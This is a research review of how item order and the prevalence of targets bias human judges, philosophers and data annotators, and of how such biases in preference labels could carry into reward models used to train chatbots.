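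When a target becomes rare, feedback seems to determine whether people become stricter or looser about what counts as one. If they learn after each item whether they were right, they find that most of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become stricter. Without feedback, they may not realize that the target has become rare, and they may take their many "no" answers as a sign that they are being too strict. An annotator who flags rude chatbot answers and never hears whether she was right might therefore start flagging merely curt ones as the chatbot improves.

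Lyu and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons of experts and novices. They asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, to look at images of white blood cells and spot abnormal cells that often indicate leukemia. The share of abnormal cells started at 50% and then dropped to 20%. Everyone did the task once with feedback and once without.

With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell abnormal when abnormal cells became rare. In the researchers' regression, the threshold rose by about 0.26 standard deviations for the professionals and 0.59 for the novices. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly. Feedback affected professionals who examined more than 1,000 blood samples a year in much the same way as those who examined fewer than 500.

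The professionals' greater precision is enough to explain why they shifted less than the novices, so their smaller shift doesn't necessarily mean they were better at resisting the influence of the mix. A judge who wants to be right as often as possible should require stronger evidence to call a cell abnormal when abnormal cells become rare. The ideal increase in this threshold is ln(4)/d, where 4 is the new ratio of normal to abnormal cells and d is the judge's signal precision. In this experiment, d was about 0.6 for novices and 1.6 for professionals, so the ideal increases were about 2.2 and 0.9 standard deviations. Both groups made between a quarter and a third of their ideal increase. Greater precision can also explain why experienced asylum judges alternate less.

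Becoming stricter may be a mistake even if it makes a judge right more often, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test. *Hip fracture or not?* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2023) reports that radiologists in a study by Evans and colleagues missed far more cancers in their daily work, where cancer is rare, than in a laboratory set with many cancers.

Zhang and colleagues compared radiologists, orthopedists and emergency physicians with medical students and doctors from other fields. Participants looked for hip fractures, without feedback, in a set of radiographs where fractures were common (80%), one where they were rare (20%), or both. When fractures were rare, the specialists were slightly less willing to report one, while the others were slightly more willing, much as in prevalence-induced concept change. Perhaps specialists are sure enough of their own answers to notice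 that fractures are rare without being told.

The evidence for this contrast is thin. The difference between the groups' shifts was barely significant (p = 0.04), and neither shift was significant on its own. The analysis also treated people who judged both sets as if they were different people. In the blood-cell experiment, professionals didn't become stricter without feedback.

Other studies found no evidence that experience protects people. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) reports that security professionals missed fake IDs when fakes were rare. Feedback shifted people's standards rather than solving the problem. *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), a large online study of skin lesions, found no sign that expertise changed the effects of prevalence, though its measure of expertise was crude. It also found that people who received feedback on a set with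 few positives stayed stricter in the next set. An annotator's standard may therefore depend on earlier batches as well as the current one.

Experts and novices may also develop the same bias in different ways. Lyu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on blood cells, by Trueblood and colleagues, in which participants knew how common abnormal cells were. Experts and novices shifted their standards by similar amounts. But modelling of their choices and response times suggested that novices mainly leaned towards one answer before looking, whereas experts evaluated the image itself differently. An expert whose reading of the image has shifted may find the bias harder to notice than someone who is guessing "normal" more often.

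### Which effects expertise reduces

The table sorts these effects by what is known about expertise.

| Effect | Who took part | Role of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter standard when targets become rare, with feedback | Laboratory professionals and novices | Seems to reduce it, perhaps only through better precision |
| Serial dependence on artificial shapes | Radiologists and students | Seems to leave it alone, but the samples were small |
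| Missing rare fake IDs | Security professionals | Experience didn't prevent it |
| Serial dependence on realistic medical images | Laypeople only | Untested |
| Fewer recalls as a mammogram session goes on | Qualified readers only | Untested |
| Fewer favorable parole rulings as a session goes on | Veteran judges only | Untested, and the effect itself is in doubt |
| Stretching a vague concept, such as "unethical", as examples become rare | Mostly laypeople | Untested |

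The untested effects include those most relevant to expert annotators, who judge realistic material in their own field for hours and often apply vague concepts such as "harmful". A fairly simple experiment could fill one of the gaps by having radiologists and laypeople match real lesions instead of gray shapes. The radiologists should see the lesions more clearly, and researchers could check whether the previous image then had less influence on them.

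## Moral judgments and other expertise without feedback

A radiologist can in principle find out whether a lesion was cancer, but nobody can check in the same way whether an act was wrong or an answer was too harmful to give. Moral philosophers are the closest thing to experts on such questions. Two experiments have compared them directly with non-experts, and neither found clear evidence that the order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments less.

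### The same two cases in either order

Both experiments used the trolley problem, which philosophers have debated since the 1960s. In one version, Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the boxcar's path. Most people think pushing is worse.

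In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs like this to professional philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside academia. Other pairs tested moral luck (a drunk driver hits either a tree or a girl) and the difference between doing harm and allowing it (snatching a drowning person's life vest or failing to offer one). Order effects were similar in size in all three groups. The table shows how many people gave Switch and Push the same rating.

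| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The shift looks largest among the ethicists, but the differences between groups are well within what chance could produce. The assimilation was mainly in one direction. People who had just condemned pushing tended to condemn flipping the switch too, while people who had just accepted flipping the switch still condemned pushing.

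Order also seemed to change which principles the philosophers endorsed. The Doctrine of the Double Effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than flipping the switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first. When the order of the moral luck cases favored the same response, the gap grew to 70% versus 28%. Among those with a PhD and a background in ethics, it was 62% versus 29%.

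Non-philosophers' views of the doctrine did not depend on the order of the cases, perhaps because they didn't see how the cases related to it. Schwitzgebel suggests that philosophers are better at finding principles to justify what they have just said. If so, expertise spread the order effect from judgments about individual cases to judgments about general principles.

### A second experiment with time to reflect

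The philosophers may have answered carelessly or had no settled opinion about the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested these possibilities in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, comparing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Because both groups were highly educated, the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of knowing philosophy.

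Each participant saw Switch and either Push or a version called Drop, in random order. In Drop, a lever drops the victim into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half were also told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine variants of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. A philosopher who knew the trolley problem could use that time to guess which case was coming next.

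The average rating for Switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, or from slightly good to slightly bad. The other cases moved less and in the opposite direction, with Push falling from 5.5 to 5.2 and Drop from 4.8 to 4.3. The share of people who rated Push and Switch the same rose from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when it came second.

Asking people to reflect did not detectably reduce the order effect, which was about as large as it was without the instructions, among both philosophers and non-philosophers. The instructions did roughly double the median time people spent on the first case, from 49 seconds to 98, and make them less likely to give both cases the same rating.

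Participants then judged two choices about saving lives. In one, a disease would kill 800 people. One program would save 200 of them for certain, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Some participants read the same options described in terms of deaths rather than lives saved. On the first of the two choices, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when they were described in terms of lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

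The second choice used the opposite wording and a different disaster, and answers shifted towards what the first wording encouraged. Again, philosophers showed no sign of shifting less.

### How large a difference the experiment could miss

The regression showed no interaction between being a philosopher and seeing a case second for the ratings of Switch, Push or Drop, so there was no evidence that order affected philosophers less than non-philosophers. The regression had at least a 95% chance of detecting a conventionally small interaction.

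The experiment was less able to detect a difference between philosophers and non-philosophers in how order affected the share of people who rated both cases the same. It had a 95% chance of detecting a difference on this measure only if the order effect was at least about 60% smaller for philosophers, in log-odds. The estimated effect was about a third smaller, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the confidence interval runs from roughly no difference to a reduction of about 70%. The experiment shows that philosophers are not immune to order effects, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from their training.

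Among philosophers, the trend went the other way. Ethics specialists were more likely to rate the pair the same when Switch came second (56%) than when it came first (26%). For the other philosophers, the figures were 52% and 42%. The specialists' shift was 30 percentage points and the other philosophers' was 10, but the difference between the shifts was not statistically significant (p = 0.06) and was one of eleven such comparisons. This result therefore doesn't show that specializing in ethics makes people more vulnerable to sequential bias.

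Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or already had a stable opinion about them, didn't show smaller order effects than other philosophers either. These comparisons were imprecise too, but the trends were towards larger effects, so expertise or a stable opinion probably didn't provide strong protection.

### Whether the shift is a mistake

A rating of Switch can't be checked against the truth the way a pitch call can, so critics have questioned whether the order effect is an error. Horne and Livengood, in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that the case against philosophers' intuitions would also count against perception, which depends on order too. Yet people still trust their eyes. Order can also carry relevant information. For example, a smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile.

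The order could also matter because the first case teaches the participant something. Someone who reads Push may realize that she objects to sacrificing one person for five, and then reasonably judge Switch more harshly. This explanation is more plausible for a beginner than for a professor who has taught the trolley problem for years. If it is right, the order should stop mattering once everyone has seen both cases.

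Participants answered the questions about the Doctrine of the Double Effect at the end, so their answers test that prediction. The first experiment contradicted it, since the order still affected philosophers' answers. The second experiment did not replicate this result, as 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. The procedure had changed, and only 66 philosophers were both unfamiliar with the earlier research and in the condition most like the original. The effect on principles is therefore much less certain than the effect on individual cases.

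Another defense is that people match their second answer to their first because they want to be consistent. Schwitzgebel thinks this is probably part of the cause. Consistency is usually a virtue in a philosopher, and someone who has condemned pushing may see no good reason to excuse flipping the switch. But two people who are both consistent in this way can still disagree about Switch only because they saw different cases first, so a wish for consistency explains the order effect without making the judgments more reliable.

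Rini (2015), in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, asks why philosophers would form a new judgment instead of remembering what they have always said. Some might have lied about their qualifications or failed to recognize the cases. Others might have had no settled answer and given one only because the questionnaire required it. Order effects would show that philosophers' considered judgments are unreliable only if they changed opinions that philosophers confidently believed to be stable.

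The second experiment was designed partly to answer this objection, and philosophers who claimed stable opinions were no less affected by order. However, Rini cites an experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright in which non-philosophers' confident judgments depended less on order. Rini also points out that even where the first experiment found its largest shifts, most philosophers could have been unaffected. She recommends asking the same philosophers twice, some time apart, and letting them answer "not sure".

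Philosophers may resist some irrelevant influences better than laypeople do. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested five effects of how a case is presented. In one story, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should divert the shark when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. The wording made no significant difference to the answers of expert moral philosophers.

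But in another story, describing outcomes as lives saved or lost influenced both groups, and the overall difference between the groups was not significant. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for testing five effects. They also tested framing rather than the order of cases, so their study can't show that philosophers resist sequential bias. It does suggest that expertise should be tested one bias at a time. In *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, Egler and Ross similarly argue that a more precise account of what philosophers are expert in can partly vindicate their intuitions.

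### Regular environments and good feedback

One explanation for why years of thinking about moral cases don't make philosophers' judgments more stable is that they never find out which of their intuitions were right. Rini notes that Weinberg and colleagues made this argument before the experiments, predicting that philosophical training would not provide the kind of feedback that builds expertise.

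The general theory comes from two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman was known for demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein for studying its successes, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that reliable intuition requires two things:

1. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning observable signs that really do go with the outcome.
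2. The person must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through practice and good feedback.

Nurses in intensive care for newborns can meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, though they couldn't at first explain how. Infection produces early signs, and the nurses had seen enough sick infants to learn them. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that would predict its performance.

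Feedback is useful only if it is accurate. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that it should be immediate. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often predicted that patients were about to develop typhoid, then examined their tongues with unwashed hands. Many of his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. Kahneman and Klein call an environment "wicked" when people learn the wrong lesson from it, as this physician did.

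Even good feedback may not reduce a person's confidence. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he understood each one. Statistics from the training school showed that the interviewers' predictions were almost worthless, but his sense of understanding each new candidate stayed just as strong. Feeling certain about an intuition therefore doesn't show that it comes from skill, which may be why philosophers' reports of stable opinions predicted so little.

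The theory roughly fits a review by James Shanteau of which professions develop real expertise. He listed livestock judges, chess masters and photo interpreters among those that do, and court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts among those that don't. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and poor at others. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more swayed than college students by whether outcomes were framed as lives saved or lives lost.

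Experts without good feedback may also apply their own standards unevenly. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A researcher then built a formula for each clinician that weighted the test scores as the clinician did. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they always treated the same scores the same way. Order effects may cause some of this unevenness, but the study didn't measure them.

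### Where the theory fits badly

Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern accuracy, not order effects, but the two are connected because expectations about streaks have less influence on a judge whose impressions are more precise. If feedback were the main factor, umpires should show the least sequential bias, asylum judges and philosophers the most, and radiologists an amount in between.

Philosophers fit the theory, and radiologists partly fit it. Mammogram readers kept finding cancers throughout long sessions. When matching artificial shapes, radiologists showed about as much serial dependence as students, but medical feedback doesn't train anyone for that task.

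Umpires still tended to alternate their calls, even though every pitch has a right answer and the league monitored them. One reason may be that an umpire who learns he missed a pitch doesn't learn that his previous call contributed to the mistake. To see the pattern, he would have to sort his calls by what came before them. Even on ambiguous pitches, where the effect was largest, he would need roughly 3,000 calls for it to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

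Asylum judges are the worst fit for the idea that experience reduces sequential bias only when people get feedback. No one can tell these judges which of their decisions were correct, and Shanteau lists court judges among the experts who tend to perform poorly. Yet asylum judges alternated between granting and denying asylum much less with experience, perhaps because they grew more confident or settled into a firmer standard without becoming more accurate.

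So people who get feedback on individual decisions can still show order effects, and judges can become less affected by order without such feedback. The philosophers' results don't prove that a lack of feedback caused their order effects, because neither trolley experiment gave feedback to some philosophers and withheld it from others. The experiments also differ from the asylum data in the task, the direction of the bias and the kind of expertise.

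### Labels such as "harmful"

Many AI training labels require both a factual judgment and a value judgment. A toxicologist who rates chatbot answers for harmfulness knows whether a mixture of household chemicals gives off a poisonous gas. She must also use her values to decide how much danger justifies refusing to help a curious user, and she won't learn from later events whether she set that limit in the right place.

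A shift like the one in Switch could change many of these labels. The ratings in the second experiment imply a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve and a team labeled everything rated 5 or higher as unacceptable, moving the average from 3.2 to 4.2 would raise the share of unacceptable labels from about 21% to about 43%. This is only an illustration, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman deliberately chose pairs of closely related dilemmas, whereas many requests in a labeling queue are obviously harmless or obviously dangerous.

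A written policy can provide a partial answer key. If it forbids chatbots from giving instructions for making a certain gas, annotators can learn whether they applied the rule correctly. But they would still be learning what the team wants, not what is harmful, and the policy will not settle every case.

Agreement with colleagues is a riskier substitute for feedback. If a whole team reviews the same examples in the same order, that order may distort everyone's rating of a borderline answer in the same way. Their agreement would then seem to confirm the label, even though it resulted from the team's own procedure, as with the physician checking for typhoid.

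Order might also affect the experts who write the policy. A team could ask ethicists to discuss difficult examples and then turn their judgments into general rules. If the first experiment's finding about philosophers' principles is correct, the order of the examples could influence the rules and, through them, every annotator who follows them. That finding failed to replicate, so this risk is still only a possibility to test.

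Researchers can detect order effects in harmfulness labels without knowing which labels are correct. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order changed people's ratings of flipping the switch, and they didn't have to decide whether flipping it is wrong.

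## What studies of annotators have found

Researchers have studied since at least 1988 how the order of items affects the labels people give them. Most of the evidence comes from crowd workers, whom online platforms pay to do small tasks. The best evidence on professionals comes from people who judge search results. The effects are usually small, and their direction varies by task.

### Alternating on yes/no questions

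Mathur and colleagues reanalyzed labels from four crowd tasks, two of which had yes/no answers. In the entailment task, workers judged whether the second of two sentences followed from the first. In the event-ordering task, they judged which of two events had happened first. Ten workers labeled each batch of 20 entailment questions or 10 event questions. The regression controlled for the experts' answer to each question and for how often the worker answered "true" elsewhere.

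The table shows the coefficient on the worker's previous label.

| Task | All workers | Without workers who gave every item the same label | Workers who were at least 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | −0.102 | −0.192 | −0.169 |
| Event ordering | +0.198 | −0.511 | −0.567 |

These coefficients are changes in log-odds, so they look larger than the percentage-point effects for asylum judges. If a worker would otherwise be equally likely to give either answer, a coefficient of −0.567 means she repeats her previous answer about 43% of the time, and −0.169 means about 48%.

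Mathur and colleagues describe the effect among all workers as slightly negative on both tasks, but their table lists it as positive for event ordering, so one of the two must be a mistake. The discrepancy matters little because neither figure for all workers differs significantly from zero, while all four figures for screened workers do.

Workers who give every item the same label probably aren't reading the questions, so order can't affect their answers. But they always repeat their previous label, which raises the pooled coefficient and can hide alternation among everyone else. Mixing lenient and strict judges causes the same problem. Controlling for each worker's usual answer only partly corrects it, because someone who answered "true" throughout one batch and "false" throughout the next would look balanced on average.

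Accuracy made little further difference. The accurate workers alternated slightly less than the broader screened group on entailment and slightly more on event ordering.

The results are less certain than the significance tests suggest, because all ten workers on a batch saw the items in the same order. Suppose most people wrongly answer "true" to a certain question, and the question before it is clearly false. All ten workers may then seem to alternate, even if the earlier question had no effect on them.

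### Repeating on translation ratings

In the third task, workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well a machine translation captured the meaning of a human one. Each batch of 100 sentences included hidden checks, such as repeated items and translations the researchers had deliberately damaged. Good workers scored the repeats consistently and gave the damaged versions lower scores. Moderate workers did so less reliably, and the researchers rejected the work of the worst group.

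Here the coefficients were positive, so each new score moved towards the one the worker had just given. All values in the table are in standard deviations of a worker's scores.

| Workers | Effect of previous score | Effect of the translation's quality | Effect of previous score, first third of batch | Effect of previous score, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.030 | 0.741 | 0.044 | 0.015 |
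| Moderate | 0.037 | 0.661 | 0.063 | 0.014 |
| Rejected | 0.192 | 0.256 | 0.179 | 0.225 |

The previous score affected rejected workers' scores about six times as much as good workers' scores, while the translation being rated affected them about a third as much. This fits the idea that people rely on the previous item when they learn little from the current one, but careless workers may also click near the same spot each time. Either way, the groups differ in measured accuracy rather than domain expertise, since the task requires only a good command of English.

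Good and moderate workers became less affected by the previous score as they went through a batch, but rejected workers did not. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the workers who improved were learning how to use the scale. The contrast effect between job candidates also faded over a sequence of interviews, so a few dozen items may be enough for someone to settle into a standard for that session.

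The regression may understate the effect. The researchers measured each translation's quality by averaging the scores of good workers, who had all seen the sentences in the same order. If they all scored a translation too high because it followed an excellent one, the average would also be too high, and the regression would treat that average as correct.

In a simpler comparison, translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a sentence with a score in the top third than after one in the bottom third, whereas a coefficient of 0.030 implies a gap of only about 0.07. The simpler comparison could overstate the effect because it doesn't control for the current translation's quality, so good translations that happened to come together would widen the gap. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only from 0.18 to 0.12. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend giving each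 worker a separate random order.

In the fourth task, workers rated the emotions in news headlines. Order had no significant effect on any single emotion. When the researchers combined the emotions, they found slight alternation among less accurate workers (−0.04) and no detectable alternation among more accurate ones (−0.01). Workers rated six other qualities between one rating of anger and the next, which may have weakened any effect.

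Mathur and colleagues left open whether experts also show sequential bias. In their data, the experts' only role was to supply the answer key for some of the tasks.

In *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019) also found that labels shifted towards earlier ones. Crowd workers rated the emotion in computer-generated faces from extremely negative to extremely positive. The researchers placed the same neutral face after two to four happy faces for some workers and after sad or angry ones for others. Between 50% and 58% of the neutral faces received a higher average rating after happy faces, and between 31% and 43% received a lower one. With only about ten ratings per face in each condition, the difference was not significant for any single face.

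Workers who saw the faces in the same order also agreed with each other slightly more than those who saw them in different orders. Their agreement was 0.250, compared with 0.219, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The difference may be due to chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if a shared order gives everyone the same bias.

### Drift over a batch and over a day

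In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied how an item's place in the batch affects its label, rather than how the preceding item does. They had 908 Americans label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, in batches of 50. Each batch went to 15 people, with three using each of five screen layouts. In one layout, annotators answered both questions on the same screen. In another, they labeled all 50 tweets for hate speech, then went through them again for offensive language.

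Annotators flagged fewer tweets as they went on. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive language. The decline was significant in only five of the ten combinations of label and layout, with no clear pattern. Beck and colleagues suspect boredom or fatigue, but they couldn't test this.

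The order of each batch was random but the same for all 15 annotators, so the slopes depend on where 3,000 tweets happened to fall, despite the 44,550 labels. The standard errors seem to have been calculated as if every label were independent. If tweets vary a lot in how offensive they are, the true uncertainty could be two or three times larger, which would leave the hate speech result in doubt. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that failed randomization could also have produced the slopes.

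*The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) examined a far larger set of labels, which judges gave to web pages for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The judges had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and auditors continued to check their work. Microsoft paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. They were trained and experienced at judging, but did not necessarily know anything about the subjects people were searching for.

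On a 100-point scale, average scores were up to 3.8 points below the overall mean in the early morning and up to 2.7 points above it during the day. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for differences between judges, so stricter judges working at night don't fully explain it. Scores also varied by about two points over the week. Improvements to the search engine usually change scores by a few points at most, so a new version could look better just because judges rated it during the day and the old one in the early morning.

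The time of day can look like session drift if a queue runs from morning to night, though it is not itself an order effect. Thomas and colleagues also found that as a session went on, scores rose by about 1.1 points an hour, varied less and took less time to give. Judges may have found it easier to assume that a page was adequate than to check.

The first label in a session also predicted later ones. After a first label of "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect". The second label was the most likely to match the first, and the influence disappeared after about ten labels. Differences in leniency between annotators could also produce matching labels, but they should raise the chance of a match equally throughout the session.

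Judges also scored a website's pages about half a point higher each time they saw the site again, so its fifth page scored about two points higher than its first. Chatbot answers have no web address, but annotators may learn to recognize a model's style. If they do, the same preference for the familiar could favor the model they see most often.

The mix of items annotators see can create a bias that extra annotators don't remove. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed experiments in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of them. Majority votes of seven missed even more, because voting magnifies whichever answer most people give. At less extreme mixes, voting reduced errors but did not remove the bias.

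Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a medical labeling platform. They kept the share of unlabeled images showing cancerous cells at 20%, but varied the share among the test images, which workers received feedback on. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the test images showed them. The items a company uses to check its annotators can therefore change how they label other items.

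### Professional search assessors

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) builds shared test sets for search engines. Its assessors read documents and decide whether each is relevant to a topic. Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin report in *Relatively Relevant* (2010) that these assessors are typically retired information analysts, so they have long experience of evaluating documents but do not necessarily know each topic.

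Thomas and colleagues cite Carterette and Soboroff's finding that TREC assessors were 22% more likely to call a document relevant if they had just called another one relevant. That is a relative increase, not 22 percentage points, and it could arise because relevant documents tend to appear near each other in the sequence.

Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, kept content nearly fixed by comparing an assessor's judgements of two copies of the same web page, made at different times. Across several collections, the verdicts differed for 15% to 19% of pairs in which at least one copy had been called relevant.

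In the largest collection, assessors changed their verdict from irrelevant to relevant on 3.0% of second copies overall, but on 8.0% when they had just judged another document relevant. Changes from relevant to irrelevant rose from 10.6% overall to 13.5% after a document they had judged irrelevant. Because the text barely differed between copies, this is better evidence of assimilation than the raw tendency to repeat labels. It isn't conclusive, since differences between topics could explain part of the increase. A topic with many relevant documents will have both more relevant predecessors and more chances to change a verdict to relevant.

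Assessors also seemed to forget or change their standard. In the largest collection, copies of a document that they judged differently were an average of 213 documents apart, compared with 131 for copies they judged alike. Seeing similar documents in between made them more consistent, perhaps by reminding them of their earlier judgment.

Other experiments on search results found the opposite of assimilation. Thomas and colleagues describe one in which judges first saw 20 documents of high, medium or low quality, then rated 28 more. Judges who started with high-quality documents gave ratings about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale than those who started with low-quality ones. Although a single document pulls the next label towards its own, a long run of good documents may raise a judge's standard.

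*Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) found that the order in which documents are shown can change labels without making annotators disagree more. The study collected 259,000 labels from assessors who were not experts in the topics or the task. Half the labels came from lists in random order and half from lists that began with the documents search engines had ranked highest. Assessors agreed with each other about equally often in both cases, but the ranked lists made them favor documents that many search engines had ranked highly, which could change how the engines compared.

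### Inconsistent preferences

The closest evidence for RLHF is about whether annotators are consistent, rather than how order affects them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels don't reflect a stable preference. They examined two datasets that use 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were.

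The researchers used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were, then looked for similar pairs that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of the 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 36% of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms. Some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in meaning, so a gap between their scores was not always a mistake.

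Large gaps remained in stricter comparisons. In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model. One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 17% of ratings on prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

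Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms. This changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half, so removing inconsistent annotators made the labels stricter.

The stricter labels aren't necessarily more accurate. Someone who rates every prompt above 85 can never give two scores 15 points apart, so people who find almost everything very harmful will look consistent whether or not they read carefully. Removing people from any panel also reverses some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

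None of the 18.6% can be attributed to sequential bias. The reported tests cover only repetition over time and changes in wording. The researchers also define a test of order consistency, in which people see the same two answers in opposite positions, but this concerns order within an item, not what the annotator judged before it. The person who scored the greeting three times may have seen a terrible answer before one rating and an excellent one before another, but the analysis doesn't test this.

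Preferences between two answers can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The researchers tested their models only on strong preferences, because weak ones were less consistent. Order might affect weak preferences most, as it did umpires' calls on ambiguous pitches, but repeating a comparison doesn't show why someone changed their mind.

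### Comparing experts with crowd workers

No known study tests order effects among experts who label preferences, such as physicians or lawyers grading a chatbot's answers. No known study compares how strongly the previous item affects experts and crowd workers who label the same queue, either. A few related studies examine expertise or item order, but not both.

Thomas and colleagues studied both novice and experienced judges, but report only how their preferences changed with which of two pages was on the left. When 1,000 novices compared a normal page of search results with an ugly neon-green version, 32% preferred the green page when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. Experienced judges comparing other pages favored the left one by about 2%. Experience may not explain the difference, because the two groups saw different pages and the neon one was an extreme case.

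According to Sakai and colleagues, Bailey and others compared assessors who had written the search topics, assessors who were experts in the task, and assessors who were neither. They examined how the assessors' expertise changed the ranking of search engines, but not how much the previous document influenced them.

Recent work on AI labels has similar gaps. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) describes how researchers tracked the speed and quality of 15 professional annotators, some with relevant domain expertise, over long sessions. But the three groups of annotators differed in rating format, not level of expertise. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowd workers' labels shifted towards an AI system's suggestions, and leaves open whether domain experts would resist them better. Even a clear finding might not apply to sequential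 bias, because an expert who confidently rejects a bad suggestion may not notice that the previous answer has changed her standard.

AI companies may already have the data to compare specialists and generalists directly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps. A company that also knows who gave each label could reconstruct the order in which each annotator labeled items. If it had sent some of the same items to both groups in random order, it could compare how strongly each group's labels depended on the same annotator's previous label.

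## From a labeling queue to a reward model

A biased label affects a chatbot only through what the reward model learns from it. The reward model receives the prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice, but not the previous item in her queue. If order effects are unrelated to the content of the answers, the reward model can't learn them as a preference, and they only add noise that makes the real preferences harder to learn. But if they affect one kind of answer more often, the reward model can learn to favor or penalize that kind.

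### What a comparison teaches

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as the classical statistical model for preference data. It gives each answer a reward, r, and makes the chance that a person prefers A to B depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives 75%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, which amounts to a logistic regression on reward differences. The formula is a convenient approximation and doesn't assume that people score responses mentally.

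The calculation also works backwards. If people prefer A with probability p, the reward gap that fits is ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of p, so a shift in the labels directly shifts the gap.

### When alternation only adds noise

Suppose annotators would prefer A to B 75% of the time if there were no order effects. Suppose also that one annotator has just chosen the left-hand answer, so she leans towards the right-hand one on the next pair. If the software randomly assigns the answers to left and right, A is on the right half the time, so on average her lean favors neither answer.

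The habit still makes some labels wrong. If 5% of labels flip at random, the data will show a preference for A of

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5%

The learned reward gap falls by about 12%, from 1.10 to 0.97. The same flips shrink the gap more when the true preference is clearer, by 23% at a preference of 95%. But this kind of noise can't create a preference where none exists, because a 50% preference stays at 50%.

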